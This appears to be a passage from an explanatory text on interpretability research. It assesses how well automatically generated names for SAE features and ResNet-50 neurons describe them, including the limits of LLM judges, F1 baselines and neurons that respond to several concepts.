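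Meissen and colleagues tried this on SAE features for synthetic faces, microscope images of tissue and satellite images. With randomly chosen negatives and the best settings for each collection, the average F1 scores were 66%, 68% and 70%. They give 50% as the score for guessing, which is right for coin flips. But a judge that always answered "yes" would get 67%, so these F1 scores alone are weak evidence that the labels are accurate.

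Precision and recall are more informative here. When a feature was active, the judge, GPT-4.1, found the named concept in 68% to 71% of the images, depending on the collection. The precision figures imply that it also found the concept in a little under 30% of the images where the feature was inactive. So the names carry information about what is in an image, but about three in ten activations occurred in images where GPT-4.1 didn't find the named concept.

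Part of the shortfall comes from the features and the judge, since even a correct name scores below 100% if the probe sometimes fires on the wrong faces or the judge misclassifies them. Meissen and colleagues also tested linear probes for known attributes of the synthetic faces, where the correct names were available. The correct names had an F1 of 88%, and the generated names had 85%.

Showing the model only the strongest activations often made the names worse. The F1 was 64% for tissue images chosen this way, compared with 70% for images drawn at random from the upper 60% of activations. One feature for pale staining responded most strongly to empty slides, which contain little stain but are poor examples of pale tissue. (Strong activations did help with the synthetic faces, which have fewer such outliers.)

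Meissen and colleagues also generated pairs of images that were meant to differ only in the feature. For faces, where a hat or glasses can be added or removed, the pairs improved the names from 66% to 67%. For tissue, they reduced the F1 from 68% to 61%. It is hard to remove "open water" from a satellite image without changing the rest.

Meissen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both as their main naming model and as the judge, so a mistake it made at both stages could go undetected. They got similar results when Qwen3-VL-8B wrote the names, but GPT-4.1 still judged them. Karmacharya and colleagues' test with GPT-5.5 has the same weakness. Oikarinen and Weng recommend using different models for naming and judging for this reason.

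A model used as a judge can also be checked against human judgements. In *CBX-Bench*, Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) had people compare pairs of CBM explanations, each a list of up to five concepts, and choose the more useful one. The summed ratings of five small open models matched 70.7% of the clear preferences, compared with 50% for random rankings. Where all three people agreed, the models' ratings matched 83%. But both the people and the models saw the correct class, and they judged usefulness, not whether each concept was visible, so an explanation that lists a tail for a fox could get a good rating even if the tail is hidden.

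### One neuron, several concepts

A single name can be wrong because a neuron may respond to more than one concept. In one of Oikarinen and Weng's examples, neuron 136 in the last group of layers of ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. Methods that use only the strongest activations name it after snow and leave out the animals.

Weaker activations also affect the network's predictions. Oikarinen and Weng switched off neurons throughout ResNet-50, one at a time, and measured how much its predictions changed on 50,000 images. On average, the 100 images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect.

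They therefore describe a neuron's activation as a weighted mix of up to ten concepts. For two concepts, it looks like this:

activation ≈ w₁ × P(snow | image) + w₂ × P(dog | image)

The probabilities come either from human labels or from SigLIP, using the formula given earlier. To test a description, they used it to predict the neuron's activations on new images and correlated the predictions with the real values. A different SigLIP model supplied the probabilities for this test. For the last layer of neurons in ResNet-50, the average correlations were as follows:

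| Description | Correlation |
|---|---|
| *Network Dissection*, one concept | 0.12 |
| CLIP-Dissect, one concept chosen with CLIP | 0.19 |
| Weighted mix, human labels | 0.29 |
| Weighted mix, SigLIP labels | 0.38 |

SigLIP's labels may have done better than human ones partly because a similar model ran the test, but they still did better when Oikarinen and Weng used a model from another family. SigLIP's labels also covered many more concepts. Even so, a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in a neuron's activation. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced the real activations with the predicted ones, the best descriptions scored 0.07 on a scale where 0 means no better than always using the average activation and 1 means a perfect replacement.

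It is also harder to infer what an image shows from a neuron that responds to a mix of concepts. Suppose a neuron's activation is exactly 2 × P(snow) + 1 × P(dog). An activation of 1 could come from an image that certainly shows a dog and no snow, or from one with a 50% chance of snow and no dog. The description is correct in both cases, but the activation alone doesn't show which case applies.
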